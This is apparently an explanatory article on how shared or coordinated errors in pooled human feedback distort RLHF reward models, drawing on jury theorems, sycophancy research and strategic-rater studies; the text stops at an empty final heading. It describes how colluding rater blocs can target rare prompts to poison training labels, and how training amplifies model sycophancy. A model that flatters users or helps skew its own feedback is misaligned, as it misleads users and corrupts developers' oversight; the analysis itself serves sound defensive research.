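# Correlated manipulation of pooled human feedback used to train AI systems

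## How human judgments are pooled and used to train AI

Correlated manipulation of pooled human feedback means skewing many people's judgments in the same direction when an AI developer combines those judgments to train a model or to choose between models. Developers collect large numbers of judgments by paying people to compare chatbot answers and by counting users' thumbs-up clicks. Public websites also let visitors vote for the better of two chatbots. A rater is anyone whose judgment enters such a pool.

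Pooling removes much of the error in human judgments, because one rater's mistakes tend to offset another's. It does not remove shared errors, which many raters make in the same direction for a common reason. They may all have watched the same misleading video, agreed beforehand how to vote, or fallen for the same flattering answer.

### From one label to a changed model

The standard method for using these judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that human raters favour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters. They first wrote examples of good responses, which the model learned to imitate, and then compared responses the model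 had produced.

Suppose one of the prompts asks what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin. One response is that the pumpkin bursts, and another lists the many factors that make the outcome hard to predict. A rater ranks the cautious response above the plain one, and that judgment is recorded as a preference label. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine responses to a prompt at a time, so one ranking gave 6 to 36 labels. Because those labels were far from independent, the model that Ouyang and colleagues were fitting overfitted after a single pass when they shuffled all the labels into one dataset, and they had to keep the labels from each prompt together.

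Developers sometimes have several raters vote on each pair of responses, but for InstructGPT a single contractor labelled most comparisons, to save money. Ouyang and colleagues pooled the judgments afterwards by fitting one model to everybody's labels. With one label per pair, nobody can see whether a second rater would have disagreed. But a habit the raters share appears in thousands of pairs and looks like a rule the model should learn.

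The model that learns from the labels is the reward model, which gives any response a score. Most developers link scores to labels with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have the scores s(A) and s(B), then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that only differences count. Fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the observed labels most probable. If 80 of 100 labels favour A, the best-fitting difference is ln(80/20), or about 1.39.

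The last step changes the policy, which is the model in training, seen as a rule for producing responses. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, this step used about 31,000 prompts without human labels, so a rater's preference for caution about pumpkins could spread to questions that no rater ever saw. This seems to have happened, since the finished InstructGPT replied to the cannonball question that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, so the raters rewarded hedging and the reward model learned to do the same.

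Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, because a policy optimised too hard for the score will produce responses that score well without being good. The weight of this penalty also affects how much damage a shared error does. In the ideal solution that Liu and colleagues give, the policy produces a response with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(s/τ), where s is the score and τ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the starting model produces responses A and B equally often, and raters judging honestly would split 50 to 50 between them. If a shared error moves ten raters in every hundred from B to A, the split becomes 60 to 40 and the fitted score difference is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With τ at 1, the trained policy produces A 1.5 times as often as B. With τ at 0.1, it produces A about 58 times as often, because the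 ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power. Real training never reaches the ideal solution exactly, but the effect is in the same direction, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also warns that errors which look minor in the reward model can grow when the policy is optimised against it.

Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy on the labels without a separate reward model. This method also relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, so a shared error in the labels enters training in the same way.

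According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nobody outside the companies knows the mix of human and AI-written labels used to train the latest models. In mathematics and some other fields, an automatic check can replace the rater. But people still do some of the labeling. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks the company uses crowd workers for.

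### Who chooses what to rate

When developers pay for labels, they decide which prompts and responses each rater sees. Users who give a thumbs-up write their own prompts and choose which responses to rate. On Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, the voter writes the prompt and the site picks the two models that answer. Contributors to Community Notes, the system through which users of X add context to misleading posts, can look for a particular note to rate, though the platform also shows them notes.

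A platform that suggests what to rate has some control over who rates it. Community Notes' *Needs Your Help ranking* describes a tab that shows contributors ten posts whose notes need more ratings, with the aim of bringing in people with different views. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a feed in Meta's own version of the system that favours recent notes and notes on posts that are spreading fast. Neither arrangement stops a determined group from going straight to the note it cares about, whereas a paid labeller who wanted to target a particular pair would have to wait for it to come up.

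Not all of these judgments are used for training. In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) reproduce a screen on which ChatGPT asks a user to pick one of two responses, and they presume that the choice will help train a later reward model. Lambert is more cautious, saying that some companies train on such choices and others use them only to compare models. X at first used Community Notes ratings only to decide which notes to show, and it shows a note when enough contributors with different points of view find it helpful. But in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed using the ratings to train AI models that write notes.

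### How raters come to share an error

Raters' judgments can shift in the same direction because the same source persuaded them. If a popular video convinced much of the country that microwave ovens destroy the vitamins in food, raters who had seen it would mark down a chatbot response that said otherwise. They would be sincere, would never have met, and would pass any test of whether a real person is paying attention. Instructions from the developer can have the same effect, as the hedging in InstructGPT suggests.

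Coordinated raters are people, or accounts run by one person, who agree to submit judgments that serve a common aim. A common example is a restaurant owner who asks twenty relatives for five-star reviews. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* reports a larger case, in which a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had already reached "helpful" status and lost that status about a day later. The timing is consistent with a successful campaign but does not prove one, because notes can also lose their status without one.

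The third route is framing by the model or the interface. Someone pastes her business plan into a chatbot and gets two responses, one that praises the plan and one that points out its flaw. She picks the praise, and thousands of other users do the same, influenced by the response itself rather than by anyone outside the conversation. This shared error teaches a model sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is wrong. After OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Interfaces have subtler effects. Lambert notes that users may think a model less intelligent if it replies too quickly, and that the opening words of a response can sway a rater far more than they should.

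The routes can overlap. The Telegram channel presumably persuaded some subscribers that the note was wrong and gave orders to others. The distinction still matters because the routes call for different remedies. A developer can look for coordinated raters by checking account records and suspicious timing, but these checks won't identify honest people misled by a video. Hiring new raters from a country where nobody saw the video would help against persuasion, but they would be just as open to flattery.

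Random error has a different effect. If 80% of attentive raters prefer response A, but 10% of all raters click without reading and split about evenly, A's share falls to 77% and the fitted score difference shrinks from 1.39 to 1.21. The reward model still ranks A first, but by a slightly smaller margin. There is a long history of mathematical work on how far such errors cancel out when raters' judgments depend on each other.

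Two careful raters can honestly disagree about the same pair without either making a mistake, because one wants a short answer and the other wants a full one. The basic formula treats them as drawing on a single set of preferences, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring real differences in values, expertise and attention biases the scores. A common fix is to multiply the score difference in the formula by a reliability number for each rater, so that a careless rater counts for less. This does little against a shared error, because the statistician measures reliability against scores that come from the same labels. If most raters make the same mistake, the few who avoid it will look unreliable, and only a check from outside the pool could show otherwise.

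Agreement among raters does not show that their judgments are good. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues split them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the preferences of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The reward models had therefore learned something the raters had in common, and not just individual quirks, but the test could not show whether it was good judgment or a shared mistake.

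### What the labels are for

Judging whether an opinion shared by raters is an error requires knowing what they were supposed to get right. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely specify this and that their practice mixes three different answers.

In the first role, which Coyne calls extension, raters stand in for the designers and judge as the designers would if they had the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this, writing, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". In the second, raters supply evidence, either about a fact (is this dose safe?) or about what a community thinks (do people here find this word offensive?). In the third, authority, raters act like a small legislature, and the developer has reason to follow their decision because of who they are, even when it believes the decision is mistaken.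 Coyne says this requires that the raters be a random or representative selection of the population and that the developer has agreed to let them decide.

The meaning of a shared opinion depends on which of the three roles the raters have. For example, four in five raters might mark down any response that quotes a swear word from a song. If their role is to extend the designers' judgment, and company policy allows such quotations, those raters are wrong and the designers may overrule them. If their role is to provide evidence of community standards, the 80% is what the developer wanted to measure, and it is accurate as long as the raters resemble the community. If the raters have authority, their majority opinion is a binding decision rather than a measurement.

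If the example involved a dose of medicine instead of the swear word, the four in five could prefer the wrong dose because they had all seen the same advertisement. Coyne treats dosage as a question of fact, and the majority's preference would not make the dose safe.

The choice also affects how a developer should check the labels. High agreement between raters is a good sign if they are tracking the designers' wishes or a fact, but if they represent a divided public, an accurate sample should contain disagreement. InstructGPT's raters had to judge whether outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that a rater could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or personal judgment. Some of the disagreement in such a pool may therefore come from raters answering different questions. Coyne proposes collecting labels separately for each quality,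 with raters and instructions suited to it, though this leaves open how to weigh the qualities against each other.

Whether a route to shared error corrupts the pool can depend on which of the three readings applies. One person with fifty accounts corrupts it under all three, including authority, because a legislature in which one member votes fifty times is not representative. Persuasion is harder to classify. Changing people's minds before a vote is ordinary politics, and raters who hold real authority are entitled to act on opinions they picked up from a campaign. Coyne would give raters this authority over politically controversial subjects, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Coyne grants that the election question has a factual answer but holds that deciding whether the chatbot should state it still calls for democratic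 input. But this is the kind of subject on which people run campaigns of false persuasion, and a campaign that misled enough representative raters about the result could produce a legitimate vote for silence.

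## When a majority of dependent judges is right

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the first mathematical result on how often a majority of raters will find the right answer to a question. People have used it since to argue that large electorates decide well. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) lists its assumptions. There are two options, one of which is correct, and each rater picks one. All raters have the same probability p of being right, and p is above one half. The raters are also independent, meaning that neither the other raters nor anything outside the group sways a rater's choice. By Condorcet's theorem, a group that meets these assumptions and has an odd number of members becomes more likely to reach the right majority decision as it grows, and that probability approaches 1.

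Suppose 101 raters independently compare two chatbot answers to a health question, and each has a 60% chance of picking the correct one. On average 60.6 of them will be right, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer raters are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

Raters who never speak to each other can still be dependent because their judgments have common causes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. They may have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or worked in the same noisy room. If one rater gets a question wrong, the evidence may have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too. Juries are the standard example. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same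 evidence* that jurors' votes depend on what they all heard in court, and adding jurors does not correct for a witness who lied.

### A source that many raters copy

The simplest model of dependence has a single opinion leader. Boland, Proschan and Tong proposed an early version in 1989. In the health example, the leader could be a popular video channel that is right on 60% of questions. On each question, every rater copies the channel's answer with probability 0.2 and otherwise judges for herself. She is still right 60% of the time, because the channel is as accurate as her own judgment. But the raters' mistakes now tend to fall on the same questions.

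When the channel is right, each rater is right with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, and a majority of 101 raters is almost certain to be right. When the channel is wrong, only raters who ignore it can be right, so each rater's probability of being right falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the majority is right only about 34% of the time. Since the channel is right on 60% of questions, the majority is right on about 74% of them (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.34).

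| Number of raters | Majority right if raters are independent | Majority right when the channel is wrong | Majority right overall with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 45% | 72% |
| 41 | 90% | 40% | 75% |
| 101 | 98% | 34% | 74% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 10% | 64% |
| 10,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 60% |

When raters copy, the majority's accuracy peaks at around 40 raters and then falls. The majority of a very large crowd is right exactly when the channel is right, so a developer who paid for 10,001 opinions would get a result no more accurate than the channel alone.

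Copying does no harm in the limit if raters do little enough of it. Let π be the probability that a rater copies. When the source is wrong, each rater is right with probability (1 − π)p, and a large majority will be right if this is more than one half. That requires

π < 1 − 1/(2p)

For p = 0.6 the threshold is one sixth, so copying with probability 0.15 would be harmless in a large enough crowd, but copying with probability 0.2 would not. Karge generalizes the threshold to any number of options. If the average rater is more likely to approve the correct option than any other by a margin Δ, the threshold is Δ/(1 + Δ). With two options Δ is 2p − 1, and the two formulas agree.

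The threshold does not depend on the source's accuracy, because it is calculated only from the questions the source gets wrong. Karge credits this extension to leaders who are better or worse than the voters to *Courts of many minds* (Spiekermann and Goodin, 2012), a study of how courts and the public influence constitutional interpretation. Above the threshold, however, a large crowd becomes exactly as reliable as its source. David Estlund found conditions in which opinion leaders make a majority more reliable, as Pivato (2016) notes in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*. If the source were right 95% of the time, the accuracy of a panel of 11 would rise from 75% to about 87%, but that of a panel of 101 would fall from 98% to 97%, because the larger panel was already more accurate than the source.

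Even taken one at a time, the questions do not all meet the theorem's conditions. On a question where the channel was wrong, the raters' remaining differences are independent, as Condorcet required, but each rater has a 48% chance of being right, and the theorem also requires more than 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "the fundamental tension between independence and competence". The more common causes an analyst holds fixed, the more plausible independence becomes, but the more likely it also is that some of the resulting cases are ones in which most people are misled.

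Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, who wrote the entry, avoid this problem with a weaker assumption about competence. Raters can do worse than chance on some questions, as long as they have a 52% chance of being right at least as often as a 48% chance, a 55% chance at least as often as a 45% chance, and so on. Larger groups are then more reliable, although they don't approach certainty if some questions mislead most people. The raters who follow the health channel don't meet even this weaker assumption. They have a 48% chance of being right on four questions in ten and never a 52% chance, so adding raters can make their majority less reliable.

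### Coordinated votes

The same threshold applies to raters who agree to vote for the wrong answer. If they cast a share b of the votes and everyone else is right with probability p, the correct answer receives on average a share (1 − b)p of the votes. This is more than half only if b is below 1 − 1/(2p), so at p = 0.6 the majority of a large panel is likely to be right only if the bloc casts less than one sixth of the votes. In the panel of 101, if twenty raters coordinated, at least 51 of the 81 honest raters would have to be right, which would happen about 33% of the time.

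That is nearly the same figure as when the channel was wrong. But the channel is wrong by accident, on four questions in ten, whereas the bloc chooses which questions to get wrong. It would do best to choose hard ones. If honest raters are right 90% of the time, the bloc needs 44% of the votes to make the majority wrong in a large pool, but if they are right 55% of the time, it needs only 9%.

A bloc below the threshold cannot reverse a comparison, but it still narrows the score difference that a reward model learns. If honest raters split 60 to 40 in favour of the correct answer and a bloc casts a tenth of all votes against it, the correct answer still wins with 54% of the vote, but the fitted score difference falls from 0.41 to 0.16.

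A bloc's influence depends on its share of the labels on the item it targets. A prompt on a rare topic might attract only 25 labels, and 20 colluders who seek it out could supply 20 of them, outvoting the five honest raters even if all five were right. In a pool of 10,000 raters, those colluders would be only 0.2% of the total, a share that looks harmless at any value of p.

Assigning raters at random removes most of this advantage. If each of the 25 labels came from a rater drawn at random from the 10,000, the colluders would supply an average of 0.05 labels. Their chance of supplying five or more, enough to pass the threshold at p = 0.6, would be about one in 600 million. Colluders who are a serious threat on a platform where people choose what to rate are therefore a negligible one when the developer assigns the work, unless they can control a large part of the workforce.

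Deciding what counts as an item is not always easy. With one label per pair, as in most of InstructGPT's data, a colluder supplies either none or all of a pair's labels. The reward model's score for a pair also depends on labels from similar prompts, so the bloc's share of labels on the whole topic would be more useful. A developer who checks only the share of suspicious accounts in the full dataset will miss a bloc that has concentrated on one topic.

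### The effective number of raters

Statisticians often describe dependence by the correlation between two raters' errors, r, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err together. If every pair of raters has the same correlation, the average of n judgments is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. This is the effective number of raters. With 100 raters and a correlation of 0.1, it is 100/10.9, or about 9. Hiring another 900 raters with the same correlation would raise it by less than one, because it can never exceed 1/r, which here is 10. Estimating r from real labels requires several raters to judge the same items.

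Karge showed that if the source is as accurate as the raters, the correlation r between two raters equals π², the probability that both copy the source. In the health example, r is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which most people would call a weak correlation. It still reduces the effective number of raters from 101 to 20, and it would reduce a million raters to 25.

The effective number measures how precise an average is, and it can mislead when used to predict a majority. Twenty-one independent raters who are each right 60% of the time would reach a correct majority on about 83% of questions, but the 101 raters who copy the channel do so on only 74%. Their share of correct votes clusters around 68% when the channel is right and 48% when it is wrong, rather than around 60%, and a single number for correlation does not capture this. Serguei Kaniovski showed in 2010 that groups with the same individual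 accuracy and the same pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracy, according to the literature review in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026).

What pairwise correlations can provide is a guaranteed minimum. Krishna Ladha proved one in 1992, which Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, restate as

P(majority right) ≥ d² / (σ² + d²)

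Here d is how far the expected number of correct votes exceeds half the group, and σ² is the variance of the number of correct votes. For 101 independent raters, d is 10.1 and σ² is about 24, so the majority must be right at least 81% of the time. With a correlation of 0.04, σ² rises to 121 and the guaranteed minimum falls to 46%. The true values are much higher, at 98% and 74%, because the formula uses only d and σ². But it holds however the correlations arise, so a developer could apply it without knowing whether raters were copying a channel or each other.

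Ladha's formula also shows that negative correlation helps, because it reduces σ². Arrhenius and Markström give an extreme case in which exactly 51 of 101 raters are right on each question, but a different 51 each time. The majority is then always right, even though each rater is right only slightly more than half the time. This is an argument for recruiting raters who tend to make opposite mistakes.

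In 1993 Ladha studied votes that depend on one shared hidden factor, such as a common source of information. Braha and de Aguiar report that a majority here still beats a single voter under broad conditions, but by less as the correlation grows. A third paper, in 1995, modelled opinions that spread like an infection. One of its models was the Pólya urn, in which each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour, so every vote makes later votes more likely to match it. In Pivato's summary, the group is more reliable than an individual but never approaches certainty.

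According to Pivato's theorem, a large crowd will find the right answer if the average correlation between its members shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows and some mild conditions on accuracy are met. This holds for majority votes, means, medians and several other voting rules.

The condition can hold even when people are strongly correlated with a few others, because those correlations raise the average only slightly. If 10,000 raters belong to separate circles of ten friends, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each circle and none between circles, the effective number is still about 1,800. A weak influence that reaches everyone can do far more damage. If every pair among the 10,000 has a correlation of only 0.04, because they all occasionally copy the same channel, the effective number is 25.

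### When raters influence one another

Raters may also pick up opinions from each other, for example on a forum where they discuss their work or a site that displays other people's votes. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2025) models this. Most voters in the model have no fixed opinion, and whenever one of them reconsiders, she copies somebody chosen at random. A few committed voters never change their minds. After a long period of copying, the voters without fixed opinions vote.

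Suppose three committed voters hold the right answer and two hold the wrong one. An ordinary voter will then be right 60% of the time. The majority of a very large crowd will be right about 69% of the time, according to Braha and de Aguiar's formula. If the ordinary voters had listened only to the five committed ones, and not to each other, their votes would have been independent, and the majority among 101 of them would have been right 98% of the time.

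The outcome depends mainly on the number of committed voters. With 30 on the right side and 20 on the wrong side, an individual is still right 60% of the time, but the majority of a large crowd is right about 92% of the time. The correlation between two ordinary voters in this model is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of committed voters. A crowd of any size is therefore equivalent to at most 6 independent raters when there are 5 committed voters, and at most 51 when there are 50, so ordinary voters who repeat what they heard add very little information.

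In the 2026 paper's model, voters sometimes adopt the opposite of what they hear. Braha and de Aguiar proved that when imitation is more common than contrarian behaviour and most of the committed influence is on the right side, the majority is more accurate than a single voter but less accurate than it would have been without discussion. If the crowd grows while the committed voices stay few, any fixed amount of contrarian behaviour eventually makes the majority no more accurate than a coin toss. This happens partly because the committed voices make up an ever smaller part of what each person hears, and partly because contrarian behaviour keeps erasing their effect.

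Braha and de Aguiar also simulated 501 voters on four kinds of network, with about eight connections per person. Networks with a few very well-connected people produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than random networks. The well-connected people seem to act as additional opinion leaders, since so many others copy them. Ring networks, in which people talk only to their neighbours, did better than random ones. On all four networks the majority was less accurate than if nobody had talked.

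These results probably make discussion look worse than it is. The ordinary voters in the model have no knowledge of their own, and they exchange opinions without giving reasons, so nobody can point out that the video misread a study. Laboratory experiments could test whether real people behave more like the model or more like a good committee. The model does support recording each rater's judgment before she sees anyone else's, as a precaution when collecting labels.

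### Errors that shift the average

A low effective number means that the average is imprecise, but does not imply that it is wrong in a particular direction. Suppose raters score answers from 0 to 10, an answer deserves a 6, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 2. The average of 100 independent scores has a typical error of about 0.2. If the correlation between scores is 0.1, the typical error rises to about 0.66, but the average is still as likely to be too high as too low.

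Now suppose the scores are independent, but the interface makes answers look more authoritative, so that each rater gives one point more than she otherwise would. The average is about 7 with either 100 or 10,000 raters, while the random error falls from 0.2 to 0.02. The expected squared error is the square of the one-point shift plus the ordinary variance divided by the effective number of raters, so adding raters reduces only the second part. The shift accounts for 1 of a total of 1.04 with 100 raters, and for nearly all of the total with 10,000.

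Suppose flattery lowers each rater's chance of picking the better answer from 60% to 45%, and the raters are otherwise independent. A majority vote among 101 raters will then be right about 16% of the time, and among 1,001 raters less than 0.1% of the time. Condorcet's theorem works in reverse here because each rater is right less than half the time, so adding enough independent raters makes the majority nearly certain to be wrong.

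Evidence is therefore needed to establish whether raters are better than chance. In *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Romaniega Sancho (2021) considered an analyst who knows nothing about the voters and treats each one's accuracy as a separate draw from a distribution centred on 50%. Under that assumption, the probability that majorities become reliable as the group grows is zero. The assumption is pessimistic, since people who can read both answers usually have some idea which is better, but it is closer to the truth for the questions that manipulators would choose.

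Romaniega Sancho's remedy is to give more weight to competent voters while leaving everyone at least one vote. In one example, two voters are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either expert alone, while a suitably weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. Those figures assume that voters are independent and their accuracy is known, but when a pool shares an error, its members' accuracy cannot be determined from their labels alone.

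Another common remedy is to replace the mean with the median, the middle score when all are put in order. If seven honest raters give an answer the scores 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 7, the mean and the median are both 6. If two coordinated raters then add zeros, the mean falls to 4.67, but the median stays at 6. It would take eight zeros, more than the number of honest scores, to pull the median down to 0. This protection applies only to scores on a scale. A preference label has just two possible values, so the median of the votes on a pair is the majority choice.

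The median also doesn't protect against an error that the honest raters share. If all seven have seen the same misleading video and each takes off two points, the scores become 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and the mean and the median are both 4. The scores are as close together as before, so the developer has no outlier to remove.

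## What theory says about training on biased or strategic feedback

A vote settles a single question, but a developer optimises a model against preference labels, which can enlarge small errors in them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this happens with raters who are honest but share a bias.

### How optimisation enlarges a shared bias

In the ideal solution, training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the score and β, the strength of the optimisation, is the inverse of the penalty weight τ. A behaviour such as endorsing a false belief therefore becomes more common exactly when the responses that show it tend to have larger multipliers than the rest. Shapira and colleagues write this as

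change in the behaviour's rate = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E(e^(βr))

where g is 1 for responses that show the behaviour and 0 for the others. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and E is the average. Both cover the starting model's responses to one prompt.

In one of their test prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says he thinks it can, which is false. Suppose the starting model endorses his belief 30% of the time, and raters prefer an endorsement to a correction by 60 to 40. The score gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, so at strength β an endorsement's multiplier is 1.5^β times that of a correction. At a strength of 1, every 30 endorsements and 70 corrections count as 45 and 70, so the trained model endorses the belief about 39% of the time. At a strength of 5, an endorsement counts 7.6 times as much as a correction,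 and the rate rises to 76% with the same rater preference. If raters had preferred corrections by 60 to 40, a strength of 1 would have lowered the rate to 22%.

The result also depends on the starting model. If it endorsed the belief only 1% of the time, training would raise the rate to 1.5% at a strength of 1 and to 7% at a strength of 5. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model already confident of the facts changes little in absolute terms. However, strong optimisation can still make a rare error several times more common.

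Developers can also optimise without further training, by generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. The covariance result has a counterpart here that depends only on the order of the scores. If 70% of responses were corrections and every endorsement scored even slightly higher than every correction, the best of four responses would endorse the belief 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), because the user would see a correction only when all four responses were corrections.

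### The bias in the labels

Shapira and colleagues trace the score gap to comparisons between a response that endorses the user's belief and one that corrects it. They take the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsement in each pair (ln 1.5 in the muscle example) and average them over all the pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula can represent the raters' preferences exactly, this average equals the mean score of endorsements minus the mean score of corrections. Weak optimisation then increases sycophancy on that prompt if and only if the average is positive.

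Training can make endorsements rarer even when they win most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten endorsements are tactful and beat corrections by 60 to 40, while one in ten is absurd and loses by 99 to 1. Endorsements win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are −0.09, so on average they score slightly lower than corrections. Very weak optimisation would therefore make endorsement a little rarer. At a strength of 1, however, the endorsement rate would rise from 30% to 37%, because training nearly eliminates the absurd endorsements and makes the tactful ones more common. A developer who compared only average scores would wrongly expect the rate to fall.

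The condition is also less reliable when the formula doesn't fit the preferences, for example because they are circular (A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A). Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the average log-odds favour endorsement but the fitted scores favour correction. They prove that a large enough bias still produces a score gap in the expected direction. How large it must be depends on how badly the formula fits.

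This bias favours whatever the user believes. Two users with opposite beliefs would both get agreement, so a developer can't remove the bias by collecting equal numbers of prompts from each side of a debate. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because a rater who shares the misconception will prefer to see it confirmed. If they are right, thumbs-up clicks should produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent raters.

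They did test how common the score gaps are. They took factual quiz questions to which someone had added a user's doubt or mistaken guess, and for each one generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to stick to the facts. They scored all 128 with public reward models that other developers had trained on human comparisons. The supportive responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, so the problem is common, but these reward models favoured the correction more often than not. Some of the gap may come from style, since the instructions to be supportive could also have made the responses more encouraging or less hedged.

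In a second test, Shapira and colleagues used a different model to generate the responses and kept the highest-scoring one for each prompt. As they chose from more responses, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model had favoured endorsement and fell on the others. The measured gap therefore predicted the direction of the change, as the theory requires, even though the theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

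### A penalty for agreement

The remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose is to subtract a penalty from the score of any response that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from making endorsement more common is

λ = (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)

where m₁ is the average multiplier of endorsements and m₀ that of corrections. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, no penalty is necessary. In the muscle example λ is ln 1.5 at any strength, which cancels the score gap exactly and keeps the rate at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that endorse the belief no more often than the starting model, this one stays closest to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. It should therefore preserve as much as possible of what the raters taught the model about other things.

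The penalty does not address the original 30%, and it requires a program that can detect endorsement. Shapira and colleagues warn that such detectors make mistakes, especially when a response supports the user through selective framing, and that a model optimised against a detector may exploit those mistakes. They did not test the penalty, but they report that Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar agreement signal from the score.

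A harder requirement is knowing which users are wrong. The penalty applies only to prompts that contain a false belief, since otherwise it would also penalize the model for agreeing with users who are right. A developer can look up the answer about muscle and fat. But when a campaign has misled the raters about a disputed subject, the developer would have to discover the error from another source before the penalty could help.

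### What a bloc does to one comparison

The same calculation works when the bias is deliberate. A bloc with less than 1 − 1/(2p) of the votes narrows the score gap without reversing it, and its effect on the trained model depends on how strongly the developer optimises. In the table, honest raters prefer response A to response B by 70 to 30, so the threshold is about 29%. The bloc always chooses B, and the starting model produces A and B equally often.

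| Bloc's share of votes | Pooled preference for A | Score gap | A's share after training at strength 1 | A's share after training at strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 | 70% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 63% | 0.53 | 63% | 99.5% |
| 25% | 52.5% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 73% |
| 35% | 45.5% | −0.18 | 45.5% | 14% |

Under strong optimisation, a small bloc barely changes the model's answers, because A wins almost completely with or without it. Near the threshold, strong optimisation magnifies the bloc's effect. When the bloc grows from 25% to 35% of the votes, A's share falls by 7 points at a strength of 1 and by 59 points at a strength of 10. A developer who looked only at the finished model's answers could miss a growing bloc until it was close to winning, even though the score gap would have been shrinking all along.

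### Raters who misreport to steer the model

A single rater may be able to gain influence by exaggerating, without joining a bloc. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want different things from a model and choose their labels to get them. The developer aims to maximise welfare, the average value of the model's behaviour to the raters.

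One of their examples has two raters. Suppose one cares only about humour and the other only about accuracy. Response A is worth 0.5 to each of them. Response B is worth 0.75 to the humour lover and nothing to the other rater. If both are honest, A has the higher total, so the developer picks A and the humour lover gets 0.5. If she pretends that accuracy annoys her as much as humour pleases her, A appears to be worth nothing to her. B then has the higher apparent total, so the developer picks B and she gets 0.75.

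Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing training methods for raters with diverse preferences are not strategyproof, and that with one of them, a single dishonest rater can ruin the result. For example, ten raters might mildly prefer an accurate response while an eleventh very slightly prefers another. The eleventh pretends to care enormously about a feature that matters to nobody, such as rhyme, in the response she prefers. Because the method adds up the estimated strength of everyone's preferences, her pretended preference can outweigh the other ten, and the winning response is worth almost nothing to anyone.

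That result does not directly apply to the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT. When a developer fits a single reward model to everybody's labels, each label counts once, however strongly the rater claims to feel. A rater can still gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite work by Siththaranjan and colleagues showing that standard RLHF implicitly follows the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each candidate points according to its position in every voter's ranking. Under the Borda count, a voter can help her favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

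### The price of a strategyproof method

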